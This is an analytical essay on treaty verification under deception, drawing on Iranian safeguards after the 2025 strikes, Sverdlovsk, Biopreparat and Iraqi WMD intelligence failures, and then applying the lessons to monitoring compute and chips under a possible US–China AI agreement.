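Samples from Natanz also contained highly enriched uranium, which could have meant that Iran was already making material close to bomb grade. Iran said the particles had arrived on second-hand parts from abroad. The agency compared them with parts from Pakistan, the original source, and largely accepted this explanation. Someone who had considered only a secret bomb programme or an innocent one would have treated the particles as almost conclusive evidence of a bomb programme. The contaminated imports made that evidence much weaker,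 though they also showed that Iran had been buying secretly from a nuclear smuggling network.

The plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom, became publicly known in September 2009. The American, British and French governments had known about it for some time. Iran wrote to the agency about the plant a few days before their leaders announced it, probably because it had realised that they knew.

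Intelligence found Fordow, and simple arithmetic cast doubt on Iran's explanation that it wanted a protected reserve in case someone bombed its main plant. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. At the output of Iran's machines at the time, they would have needed roughly 40 years to enrich enough uranium to run one large power station for a year, but they could have enriched enough for about one bomb a year. Later attacks make Iran's explanation sound less far-fetched than it did then. Still, the plant's size was much better evidence of its purpose than its location, since a government that feared an attack might bury either a civilian or a military plant.

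From 2019, the IAEA used the protocol's complementary access to visit three undeclared locations elsewhere in Iran (Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad) and found man-made uranium particles at all of them. By June 2025 Iran still had not given the agency a credible explanation. Because Iran handled this material long ago, the findings are stronger evidence of past concealment than of a current bomb programme.

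### Iran after the June 2025 strikes

On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined in on 22 June, and the two countries began attacking again on 28 February 2026. Before June 2025 inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Since then Iran has kept them out of every site hit in the June attacks.

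Inspectors lost continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record that lets them rely on an earlier measurement. If they weigh a container of uranium, seal it and watch it with a camera, they know months later what is inside without weighing it again. If they lose the camera and cannot check the seal, they no longer know whether the measurement still holds. Inspectors should normally check highly enriched uranium every month, according to AP's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment*. By late November 2026 they had not checked Iran's for more than 17 months.

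| Question | When the attacks began in June 2025 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How much 60% uranium does Iran have? | 440.9 kg | Nobody outside Iran can verify it |
| Where is it? | At declared sites, including tunnels at Isfahan | Probably mostly in the Isfahan tunnels |
| How many centrifuges does Iran have? | Unknown since February 2021 | Still unknown |
| Where is the new Isfahan enrichment plant? | Declared, with a first inspection due on 13 June | Unknown |

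The figure of 440.9 kilograms is fairly reliable. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) explains that inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms and that the agency estimated the other eight from Iran's reports and the plants' past operating records. If all of the uranium is 60% uranium-235, it contains about 265 kilograms of that isotope. The agency considers 25 kilograms enough that a country might be able to make a bomb, so the stockpile would be enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment.

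Analysts therefore know fairly precisely how much enriched uranium Iran had when the bombing started, but not whether Iran has since moved it, lost it under rubble or enriched it further. Another study of the old operating records might reduce the uncertainty about the last eight kilograms, but it wouldn't help analysts find out what has happened to the uranium since then, which now matters more.

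Satellite pictures help a little. The agency saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. Iran might have been moving the uranium out, clearing debris or protecting the entrance from another attack, any of which would explain the traffic. When the agency also saw activity at Natanz and Fordow, it said it could not confirm the purpose without access, according to Newsday. An American think tank's study of Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz, found that pictures could not reliably establish its depth or layout, according to Iran International.

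Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said in October 2026 that there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the bombed sites (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). That is fairly good evidence about those sites but weak evidence that Iran isn't enriching uranium, because a government with a secret plant elsewhere would also leave the ruins alone. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group that specialises in nuclear programmes, lists other places where uranium might be buried, including Fordow and an older tunnel at Natanz. It complains that the agency's June report gave less detail on the uranium's location than Grossi had given in interviews.

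Iran declared the new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, so it is not strictly undeclared, but inspectors have never seen it. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnel network. The IAEA does not know its exact location or whether it holds nuclear material, and by November 2026 the agency was "increasingly concerned", according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The lack of a centrifuge count makes this worse, because most of the work of enriching uranium to bomb grade is done by the time it reaches 60%. Iran could do the rest with fairly few centrifuges in a fairly small building.

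The case for collecting more information in Iran is very strong, and so is Iran's reason for resisting it. According to The Business Times, military action followed the agency's findings twice in 18 months, and Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, Iran may think that the access needed to show compliance would also show its enemies what to bomb next. It may also be hiding something. Either explanation would account for a refusal, so the refusal alone does little to distinguish them.

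American efforts to collect information by other means may have made it harder for inspectors to get access. In 2026 the State Department offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran replied that the money could tempt inspectors to spy, and Grossi wrote back promising that inspectors would protect confidential information.

On 19 November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a meeting of the agency's board (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran said it would not admit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and the United States had met its conditions. Inspectors can still visit the Bushehr power station, but it matters much less. Grossi has proposed that inspectors return gradually. The Isfahan tunnels would be a sensible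 place to start, because even one visit could provide a measurement to settle several rival explanations.

### Counting the programmes nobody found

Wider collection came closest to solving a case on its own in Syria, where anyone who knew reactors could recognise one in photographs taken inside the building. It also revealed Iran's sites at Natanz and Fordow, but inspectors needed laboratory work to show that Iran had tested centrifuges, and analysts needed calculations to question Fordow's purpose. In Iraq, analysts had pictures of the main plant but didn't know what they were seeing until inspectors had walked through it and a defector had described the project. In North Korea, chemical analysis showed that the country's declaration was false.

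Katz's remark about successful concealment applies to all these cases, so they can't show how often collection works. Collection might have detected nearly every secret programme since 1991, or only half.

Statisticians estimate the size of hidden populations by comparing independent searches. Suppose human sources reveal six secret sites, satellites reveal five, and three sites are on both lists. Satellites have found half of the sites that human sources found, so if the two methods work independently, satellites have probably found about half of all sites. That would make ten in total, eight of them known and two still hidden. If the two lists had only one site in common, the estimate would be 30. Secret nuclear sites are too few for this to give a reliable answer, and analysts often point satellites at places that informants have named, which makes the lists overlap too much and the estimate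 too low. But intelligence agencies could at least record which source found each site first, and whether another would have found it without the tip.

Countries that later opened their records would provide better evidence. South Africa did so in the 1990s, Libya after 2003 and Syria in 2026. For each hidden building in those records, researchers could check whether foreign agencies had already photographed it and what their analysts had written about it. If the files contain many mislabeled pictures, as at Tarmiya, the next grant should go to analysts. If most of the buildings don't appear in the files, the case for wider collection would be stronger than it is based on these four countries alone.

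## Concealment and false suspicion: Soviet biological weapons and Iraq in 2003

In the 1970s and 1980s the Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme in breach of a treaty it had signed. When anthrax escaped from one of its laboratories, the Soviet government offered an innocent explanation that some able American scientists believed. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had weapons it no longer had, and they took Iraq's truthful denials for lies. The psychology experiments left open whether more data helps when the other side can shape it, and both cases bear on that question.

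### Hiding and showing

Denial hides an activity from collection, while deception arranges evidence so that observers reach a false conclusion. Deceivers can even use true information if they select it to mislead, as Bruce (2020) notes in *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline*, a history of American efforts to counter both.

Barton Whaley, an American scholar of military deception, argued that there are only three ways to hide something real and three ways to show something false. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Are We Deceiving Anyone* (1989) illustrates them with wartime examples, but each has a counterpart in treaty cheating.

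| Method | What the deceiver does | How a treaty cheat might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Makes the real thing blend in or disappear | Lowers a missile into a hole in a factory floor |
| Repackaging | Makes the real thing look like something else | Puts plain walls and a roof around a reactor |
| Dazzling | Confuses the observer with too much activity | Moves hundreds of identical lorries between sites |
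| Mimicking | Makes one thing imitate another | Presents a dummy warhead for dismantling |
| Inventing | Creates something that doesn't exist | Builds a false missile ramp |
| Decoying | Draws attention somewhere else | Guards an empty building to use up inspectors' visits |

*Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980) distinguishes deceptions that confuse the victim from those that mislead by making one wrong answer look certain. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies confused Germany by threatening to invade Scandinavia, Italy and several other places, and Germany kept forces in Norway and the Balkans that it needed in France. In 1941 Germany misled Stalin by passing off its build-up on the Soviet border as an exercise connected with an invasion of Britain. Stalin wrongly felt sure that an ultimatum would come before any attack.

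A general gains more by misleading an enemy than by confusing one, because a misled enemy puts troops in the wrong place. A government that cheats on a treaty often needs only to create doubt, because other governments rarely act on a violation they can't prove. A few contradictory reports may do that as well as a perfect cover story.

Either way, the deceiver needs channels to reach the victim, such as newspapers, double agents or the victim's own satellites. John LeHockey, a Marine Corps major, argued in the U.S. Naval Institute article that heavier surveillance can help a deceiver. Victims look for confirmation from a second source, and more surveillance gives the deceiver more places to plant it.

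### Lies that fit what people already believe

Heuer (1981) argued in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* that analysts fit new reports into the picture they already have. This makes it much easier for a deceiver to strengthen a victim's existing belief than to change it, and it means a deception can usually survive some leaks.

Heuer backed this up with Whaley's study of 68 cases of surprise or deception in war between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91% of the cases in which someone tried it, and 79% of the cases exploited what the victim already believed. The first figure is probably too high, because historians are less likely to find deceptions that nobody noticed or acted on.

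Whaley also found ten cases in which a detailed military plan reached the enemy before an attack. The enemy believed all five of the fake plans and dismissed four of the five genuine ones as fakes. It therefore judged only one of the ten correctly, compared with about five expected by chance. The sample is tiny, but the pattern makes sense because a deceiver can write a fake plan to match the enemy's expectations, while a real plan for a surprise attack usually contradicts them.

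Egypt exploited an expectation in this way before the 1973 war. According to Jack Davis's essay, its government reinforced analysts' belief that it would rebuild its air force before attacking, while planning to hold off Israeli aircraft with Soviet surface-to-air missiles.

People also see deception where there is none. Deception is an attractive explanation because it makes confusing events part of an enemy's malicious plan. Heuer thought that a belief in deception was almost impossible to disprove once someone had adopted it, since an analyst can make nearly any evidence fit. His example was Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet intelligence officer who defected in the 1960s. Bruce recounts that the CIA's suspicions of him lasted a decade and fed a theory of an all-embracing Soviet "master plot". In November 1977 Israeli military intelligence judged that Egyptian President Sadat's offer to visit Jerusalem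 was most likely cover for an attack. Sadat made the visit, and the two countries signed a peace treaty in 1979.

In his essay for Daniel and colleagues, Heuer concluded that, paradoxically, analysts who are more alert to deception are more likely to be deceived. An alert analyst trusts every report a little less, so existing beliefs count for more, and reports that contradict them look planted. If the deceiver is reinforcing those beliefs, the analyst will discard the true reports and keep the false ones. Heuer limited the paradox to deceptions of this kind. When a deceiver is trying to change a correct belief, the analyst does better to hold on to it.

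Heuer concluded that better collection was unlikely to reduce vulnerability to deception much, and that any defence had to concentrate on analysis. A case that Bruce describes suggests that Heuer was a little too pessimistic about collection. The Soviet Union built deep bunkers near Chekhov and Sharapovo, outside Moscow, to shelter its leaders in a war, and disguised them as research facilities. In the early 1980s a US Air Force group exposed them by searching ten years of satellite pictures for oddities and changes. A disguise that works in one photograph may not hide ten years of construction, so the discovery needed a long run of pictures as well as people willing to go back through them.

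### What a cheat can supply cheaply

Likelihood ratios show why some data is of so little use here. Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a state has a secret weapons plant. The table gives invented figures for four kinds of reassuring evidence, each considered separately.

| Evidence | Probability if cheating | Probability if complying | Ratio | Chance of cheating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
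| A minister denies everything | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 20% |
| The building looks like a vaccine plant | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 19% |
| A tour arranged months ahead goes well | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 18% |
| Inspectors arrive without warning, take samples where they like and find nothing | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 7% |

A cheating state will supply reassuring evidence whenever reducing suspicion is worth the effort. Denials take almost no effort, and repainting a plant or rehearsing a tour takes little. A cheat is therefore almost as likely as an honest state to offer such evidence, so the ratio of the two probabilities approaches 1. A surprise visit provides stronger evidence because a cheat would have to clean a working plant thoroughly every day to be ready for one.

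Ten arranged tours would still leave the chance of cheating near 18%, because a state that can stage one tour can stage ten. An analyst who treated the tours as independent would apply the ratio ten times and lower the chance to about 8%, nearly as far as the surprise visit does. More data can therefore make a judgement worse if the analyst doesn't notice that the suspected state is producing it.

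J. Michael Waller, who wants arms controllers to take denial and deception more seriously, holds in *Waller addresses Harvard panel on denial & deception in arms control* that every nuclear power practises them. If he is right, then by the same logic, catching a state doing so is weak evidence that it is breaking a treaty. For example, if the probability of catching a state doing so were 0.95 for cheats and 0.80 for other states, a discovery would raise the probability of a violation from 20% to only 23%.

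### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It did not provide for inspections, and it let states keep dangerous microbes for protective and peaceful purposes such as making vaccines.

In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg). American agencies concluded that spores had escaped from a military microbiology laboratory in the city. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals.

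The meat story fitted what doctors already knew, that livestock catch anthrax and people can catch it from their meat. In 1988 Soviet physicians travelled to the United States and described the outbreak in detail. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-standing opponent of biological weapons, and several other American scientists judged their account plausible. Meselson had some reason to doubt official accusations. In 1981 Washington had accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins in South-East Asia, and his research pointed to bee droppings as the source of the supposed poison.

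But the Soviet government could have arranged all of the visitors' evidence. The KGB had taken the hospital records, so nobody could check the account against them. A government hiding a leak was about as likely to present a coherent story about contaminated meat as a government that had actually had an outbreak from it. The 1988 visit gave American scientists more data but made some of them more confident in the wrong explanation.

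The two explanations did predict different things, and some of them were hard to fake.

| Where to look | If the cause was tainted meat | If the cause was a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Victims' bodies | Infection mainly in the gut or skin | Infection through the lungs |
| Victims' homes and workplaces | Wherever people bought the meat | Downwind of the laboratory |
| Animals | Infected before the people were | Infected downwind, at about the same time |

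In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Meselson took a team to the city. Local pathologists had kept tissue and notes from the autopsies, which showed that victims had breathed in the spores. The team interviewed families to find out where each victim had been in early April 1979. Their map, published in *Science* in 1994, put most of the victims in a narrow zone running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther south along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction shortly before people fell ill.

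If one in twenty of the city's people lived or worked in such a zone and the disease struck at random, the chance that even five victims would all come from the zone would be about one in three million. This overstates the case against bad meat, which would not infect people at random, since neighbours use the same shops and colleagues the same canteen. A shop could explain a cluster of victims, but it would be very strange for that cluster to extend downwind from a military laboratory and into the countryside.

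Meselson's team used ordinary data, including addresses, work shifts, weather records and preserved tissue. These data were decisive because the Soviet government had not prepared them for foreign investigators. American intelligence had reached the correct conclusion long before, but could not convince sceptics who remembered the toxin charge. Boris Yeltsin, who had run the region for the Communist Party in 1979, acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible.

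### The people inside Biopreparat

Proof of a leak would not have shown that the Soviet Union was making weapons, because the treaty allowed defensive research. Satellites could photograph Soviet institutes but could not show what the fermenters inside were making. The proof came from people who had worked in the programme.

In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation that did secret weapons work. In Whaley's terms, this was repackaging on an industrial scale. Biopreparat employed real microbiologists and made real medicines, so much of the evidence for its cover story was true.

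The CIA had suspected Nosenko of being a plant, but Pasechnik probably was not one, because Moscow had little to gain by sending someone to expose a treaty breach it was trying to conceal. He could still have been inventing things for his own benefit, and his testimony alone could not rule that out. London and Washington pressed Moscow, and in January 1991 their experts visited several of the sites he had described. They met evasions and saw equipment that was hard to explain, but left without proof.

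Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, had been on the Soviet side of that visit. He moved to the United States in 1992 and could describe both the weapons work and the efforts to hide it from the visitors. His account supported Pasechnik's, and the same year Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had continued in violation of the treaty. Human sources were decisive in exposing the programme as a whole, and more photographs or official tours would have added little. Analysts also needed to recognise which of their sources Moscow would never have chosen to give them.

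### Aluminium tubes

In 2004 President George W. Bush appointed a commission led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, to examine American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. The Silberman-Robb Commission (2005) told him in its covering letter that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

The agencies had judged in a National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons and mobile plants to make them, and probably had up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. The Silberman-Robb Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq compares these judgements with the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion. The group found that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991. It found no biological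 stockpiles, no mobile weapons plants and no substantial chemical stocks.

The commission thought analysts had good reason to suspect Iraq, which had used chemical weapons, obstructed inspectors and failed to account for stocks it had once declared. But it faulted them for letting that suspicion harden until they demanded proof that Iraq did not have weapons, and some of them treated contrary evidence as a sign of concealment. In November 1990 analysts had seen no organised nuclear weapons programme and inferred that an Iraqi bomb was probably years away. The discovery in 1991 of how much Iraq had hidden embarrassed them, and by 2002 many of them took a similar lack of evidence to mean that Iraq was hiding weapons programmes.

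Until 2001, US intelligence agencies had seen no firm sign that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. They then learned that it was trying to buy tubes of a strong aluminium alloy. The CIA judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's main nuclear experts, thought that they suited centrifuges poorly and were more likely to be bodies for 81-millimetre artillery rockets. In 1996 Iraq had declared to inspectors a rocket that used tubes of exactly the same size and material. The Army's experts on conventional weapons agreed with the CIA and thought the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. They were wrong, but their view made the CIA more confident.

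Almost everyone agreed that the tubes could be used in a centrifuge, and the CIA stressed that consensus to policymakers. But Iraq was making the rockets, so it would have wanted tubes like these with or without a centrifuge programme. The purchase alone was therefore weak evidence of such a programme, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. The unusually tight manufacturing tolerances were better evidence for centrifuges. The Iraq Survey Group later found that engineers had tightened them in the hope of making the rockets more accurate, and partly to satisfy a demanding boss. It admitted that this did not explain everything, since Iraq was also accepting rougher tubes made in Iraq for the same rockets.

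Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, and the CIA told policymakers that this was probably a "cover story". The CIA was right not to be reassured, because Iraq would have said the same thing whether the tubes were for rockets or centrifuges. But for the same reason, the claim was no evidence of a centrifuge programme. The Silberman-Robb Commission concluded that analysts had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved", a defect it shared with Katz's remark about successful Soviet concealment.

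### Judgements stacked on judgements

The agencies then built on this judgement. If the tubes were for centrifuges, Iraq was restoring its ability to enrich uranium, and if it was doing that, it would probably have a bomb within the decade. If each of three such steps has an 80% chance of being right, given that the one before it is, the chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. Heuer had warned that people decide whether to believe a doubtful report and, if they do, treat it as wholly reliable. Someone who does that at each step will feel 80% sure of the final conclusion.

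The agencies' agreement also hid how little evidence they had. Every agency except the State Department's intelligence bureau accepted that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme. But the Energy Department, which was best qualified to judge the tubes, rejected them as evidence, although they were the main evidence for the other agencies. It relied instead on Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, the regrouping of its nuclear scientists, activity at suspect sites, and reports that it had sought uranium in Africa. No other agency put much weight on the African reports, which turned out to depend on forged documents, and sources had linked one magnet purchase to missiles.

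### Curveball

Virtually all the agencies' information about the mobile biological weapons plants came from one Iraqi informant, codenamed Curveball. German intelligence had questioned him, and according to the National Security Archive the CIA got his information only indirectly. *The Curveball Saga* (Drogin and Goetz, 2005) reports that after the war his German handlers said they had warned the Americans that his claims were "not proven". The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* adds that he was not in Iraq at some of the times when he claimed to have worked on weapons there. In principle, someone could have checked his movements before the war without seeing a weapons plant.

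The Silberman-Robb Commission concluded that CIA analysts gave Curveball's reports too much weight because the reports matched what the analysts already believed. Heuer's point about familiar lies applies here even though Curveball was not working for Iraq, because an informant with his own reasons to lie could supply false evidence of guilt as easily as a minister can deny guilt.

In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations Security Council that Iraq had biological weapons, relying chiefly on an informant known as Curveball. Serious doubts about Curveball had surfaced inside the intelligence agencies by then, but nobody told Powell, who was trying to remove questionable material from the speech. The speech also included a claim from another informant whom the agencies had officially discredited almost a year earlier. The Defense Intelligence Agency had never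 recalled his report, so analysts went on using it.

The president's daily briefings made this worse because repeated short articles on one subject looked like mounting confirmation, even when they all drew on the same source.

### When satellites look more often

US intelligence agencies believed that Iraq was making chemical weapons again partly because satellite pictures seemed to show growing activity at suspect sites. The Silberman-Robb Commission found that the apparent increase may have arisen because the United States had begun to photograph the sites more often. The analysts did not realise that this could account for the change, and the people who ran the collection had not adequately explained its limits to them.

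Suppose that a suspicious type of lorry is at a depot on one day in ten, year after year. If a satellite photographs the depot four times a month, analysts will see the lorry about five times a year. If the satellite switches to 20 pictures a month, they will see it about 24 times a year, and a chart of sightings will appear to show activity growing fivefold, although the lorry still appears in one picture in ten. Analysts can avoid the mistake by dividing the sightings by the number of pictures, but they need to know how many pictures the satellite took, including those without a lorry that nobody sent them.

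This is the clearest Iraqi example of extra collection producing a false alarm. More frequent pictures could have improved the estimate and shown analysts that nothing had changed, because they measured much more accurately how often the lorry came.

### What the inspectors found

United Nations inspectors left Iraq in 1998 and returned in November 2002. Hans Blix led the teams looking for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, while the IAEA looked for nuclear work. By March 2003 they had carried out hundreds of inspections, including some at sites that foreign intelligence services had suggested. They found no stocks of banned weapons and no sign of a revived nuclear programme. They did find a few empty chemical warheads, and missiles that flew farther than the United Nations allowed. Iraq began to destroy the missiles, which were almost the only subject on which American intelligence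 had been right.

The IAEA also examined the tubes and agreed with the Energy Department that they were probably for rockets. It reported that the documents about uranium from Niger were not authentic. All this was new data from people on the ground, and much of it concerned claims central to the American case. Yet the CIA and the Army's experts did not change their view of the tubes, and the CIA still attributed the general lack of information partly to Iraq's skill at hiding things.

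How far the inspectors' results should have lowered analysts' confidence depends on whether the searches were independent. Suppose analysts were 90% sure that Iraq had hidden weapons and named 30 places to search, each with a 10% chance of yielding something if the weapons existed. If those chances were independent, all 30 searches would come up empty only about 4% of the time if Iraq had hidden weapons, so the analysts' confidence should fall from 90% to about 28%. But if they believed that one excellent concealment scheme protected every site, 30 empty searches would be no more informative than one, and they would still be 89% sure.

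Officials who dismissed the inspections were in effect assuming that such a scheme existed. That was conceivable, and Iraq had hidden a great deal before 1991. But if they believed Iraq could conceal everything, they should also have been less sure of their own information, since most of it concerned lorries, purchases and informants that Iraq would then have hidden from them.

The commission also blamed collection. The United States had no embassy in Iraq and gathered very little on its weapons in the years before the war. But more informants of the usual kind might not have helped much. Only a handful of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to halt the nuclear programme and destroy his chemical and biological stocks, so a well-placed general might have sincerely told a spy that the weapons existed.

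Political pressure may also have mattered. The commission found no evidence that it had changed the agencies' assessments, largely because the analysts said it had not. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) fairly objected that the commission had examined only the agencies, so nobody could judge from its work whether the White House had pushed them too hard. If officials had already decided on war, better analysis of the inspectors' results might have changed the estimate but not the policy.

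### Naming the observation beforehand

Heuer advises analysts to ask whether missing evidence would have been visible. This question matters most when the other side may be hiding the evidence. Sverdlovsk and Iraq both suggest a stricter rule, in which analysts write down before collecting anything which observation would count against deception and how much it would change their judgment.

The rule has a mathematical basis. Let C be the claim that a state is cheating and E be an observation that might or might not occur. Then

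P(C) = P(E) × P(C | E) + P(not E) × P(C | not E)

Analysts' current estimate of the probability that a state is cheating should equal the average of the estimates they would hold after seeing a piece of evidence and after not seeing it, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If seeing the evidence would raise the estimate, not seeing it must lower it. Analysts who become more suspicious when inspectors find something, but no less suspicious when they find nothing, are making a mistake whether or not the state is cheating.

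Suppose analysts put the chance of a hidden plant at 60%. They expect a surprise visit to find traces half the time if the plant exists, and 2% of the time if it doesn't. Traces would raise the estimate to 97%, and a clean result should lower it to 43%. If they write down 43% in advance, it will be much harder to explain away a clean result. They may also realize they think the visit can't find anything, in which case they should say so before the inspectors set out.

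In 1980 someone could have written down what a map of the Sverdlovsk victims would look like under each explanation. Scientists would then have known to ask the visiting doctors for the victims' addresses in 1988. A refusal would have been informative, since a government with nothing to hide but bad meat had little reason to withhold the addresses. In 2002 the agencies could have agreed on a list of what the IAEA would find if Iraq's tubes were for centrifuges, and asked both the Energy Department and the CIA to sign it.

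The rule has weaknesses. A state that learns what its accusers are looking for can try to supply it, so analysts should choose observations that are hard to fake and keep the list secret. Analysts may also change the criteria partway through, as the American analysts did in 1973, so someone outside the team should hold the list. Heuer suggested a separate staff to argue the case for deception. But he observed that people employed to watch for something tend to overestimate its likelihood, and his proposed staff would have the same problem unless part of its job was to say when deception had become unlikely.

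Sometimes analysts cannot name any observation that would count against deception. Their suspicion then rests on their initial beliefs, and the kinds of new data they can get will not change it in either direction. A government is better off learning this before it demands inspections than after the inspectors find nothing.

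## What could be observed under an agreement on AI

No agreement in force obliges the United States or China to tell the other what AI models it is training. Negotiators of such an agreement could decide in advance what a violation would look like and who could notice it, a chance American analysts missed with Iraq's aluminium tubes.

War on the Rocks describes an imaginary agreement between two countries that makes a good test case. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run (the computation that produces a model) above a set amount of compute. Failing to declare one would be a violation. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters of AI chips would keep records designed to show any tampering. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if the evidence pointed to a violation. Neither country would have to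 train less, but each would get some warning of what the other was doing.

As an invented example, suppose the threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations and a chip averages 10^15 a second. A run at the threshold would take about 28 million chip-hours, or 58 days on 20,000 chips.

### Where the talks stand

American and Chinese officials are discussing something much smaller. On 25 September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day in nearly identical words, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces.

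In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. His example is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country. A channel limited to such reports would not reveal a secret training run that went smoothly.

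In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026).

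VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains the military agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's state news agency, according to which Xi called more generally for joint work to keep AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

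A military promise to keep humans in control of decisions would be very hard to monitor, because nobody outside a command post can easily tell whether an officer weighed a decision or just approved what the software proposed. A large training run would be much easier to monitor, because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks.

### Sources of data and their readiness

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) drew on 18 expert interviews to survey what monitors could use to check a country's declared compute and confirm that it has no undeclared compute. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do both jobs once complete. Three are technical: features built into chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The paper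 treats satellite images and open sources as weaker supplements.

In their 2024 Machine Intelligence Research Institute report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart put more weight on chip records and visits to data centres. The table combines the two surveys.

| Source of data | What it observes | What the inspected side must accept | Readiness |
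|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and supplier records | How many AI chips exist and who has them | Reports from factories, sellers and owners | Needs a secure supply chain and an early start |
| Data-centre inspection | The number of chips on site, and whether any leave | Foreign visitors and cameras | Possible now |
| Features built into chips | What a chip has run, or roughly where it is | Chips that both sides trust, perhaps in place of existing ones | Some features are common, but not secure enough |
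| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Jointly vetted devices on its cables | Unsolved technical problems |
| Power meters and re-running of work | Total activity, and whether a sample of the declared work gives the declared result | Meters, and copies of its code and data in a secure place | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What staff know | Staff who can talk safely | Simple and precedented, with uncertain results |
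| National intelligence | Whatever agents and intercepts can reach | Nothing | In use, but hard for others to check |
| Satellite pictures and open sources | Buildings, cooling and power supply | Nothing | In use, but weak alone |

### Counting the chips

Monitors must locate the chips before they can attach anything to them. Scher and Thiergart propose finding the chips through owners' reports and inspections, or by monitoring the factories, and then keeping them under observation. Advanced chips come through a narrow supply chain, so supplier records should be unusually informative.

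However, American records probably cover a shrinking share of China's chips. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips that the US still lets them buy, because they are trying to develop their own. Monitors would need records from Chinese factories. They would also need help from other countries, since Chinese companies can rent computing power in data centres abroad. AsiaOne reports that the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on such rentals in November.

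The count would have to be very accurate. Suppose a country's records list a million chips and inspectors can account for 98% of them. The missing 20,000 are enough to finish a training run at the threshold in 58 days. But chips fail, owners scrap them and records get lost, so an honest country might easily show a gap that size. The gap would be a reason to ask questions, but fairly weak evidence of cheating.

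A chip could also help to prove its location. Servers at known places would send it a query, and it would reply with a signature made with a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the query must have come from less than 1,000 kilometres away. This would show the chip's general area but not the building, which the owner might prefer. Scher and Thiergart think most chips would first need better protection against tampering.

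Inspectors could begin counting chips immediately, and Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. A visit can establish how many chips there are, but a rack of chips looks the same whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions (inference). The main difficulty in counting chips is collection, because many companies in several countries hold the records, and analysis cannot reveal chips that none of them reported.

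### Checking what declared chips do

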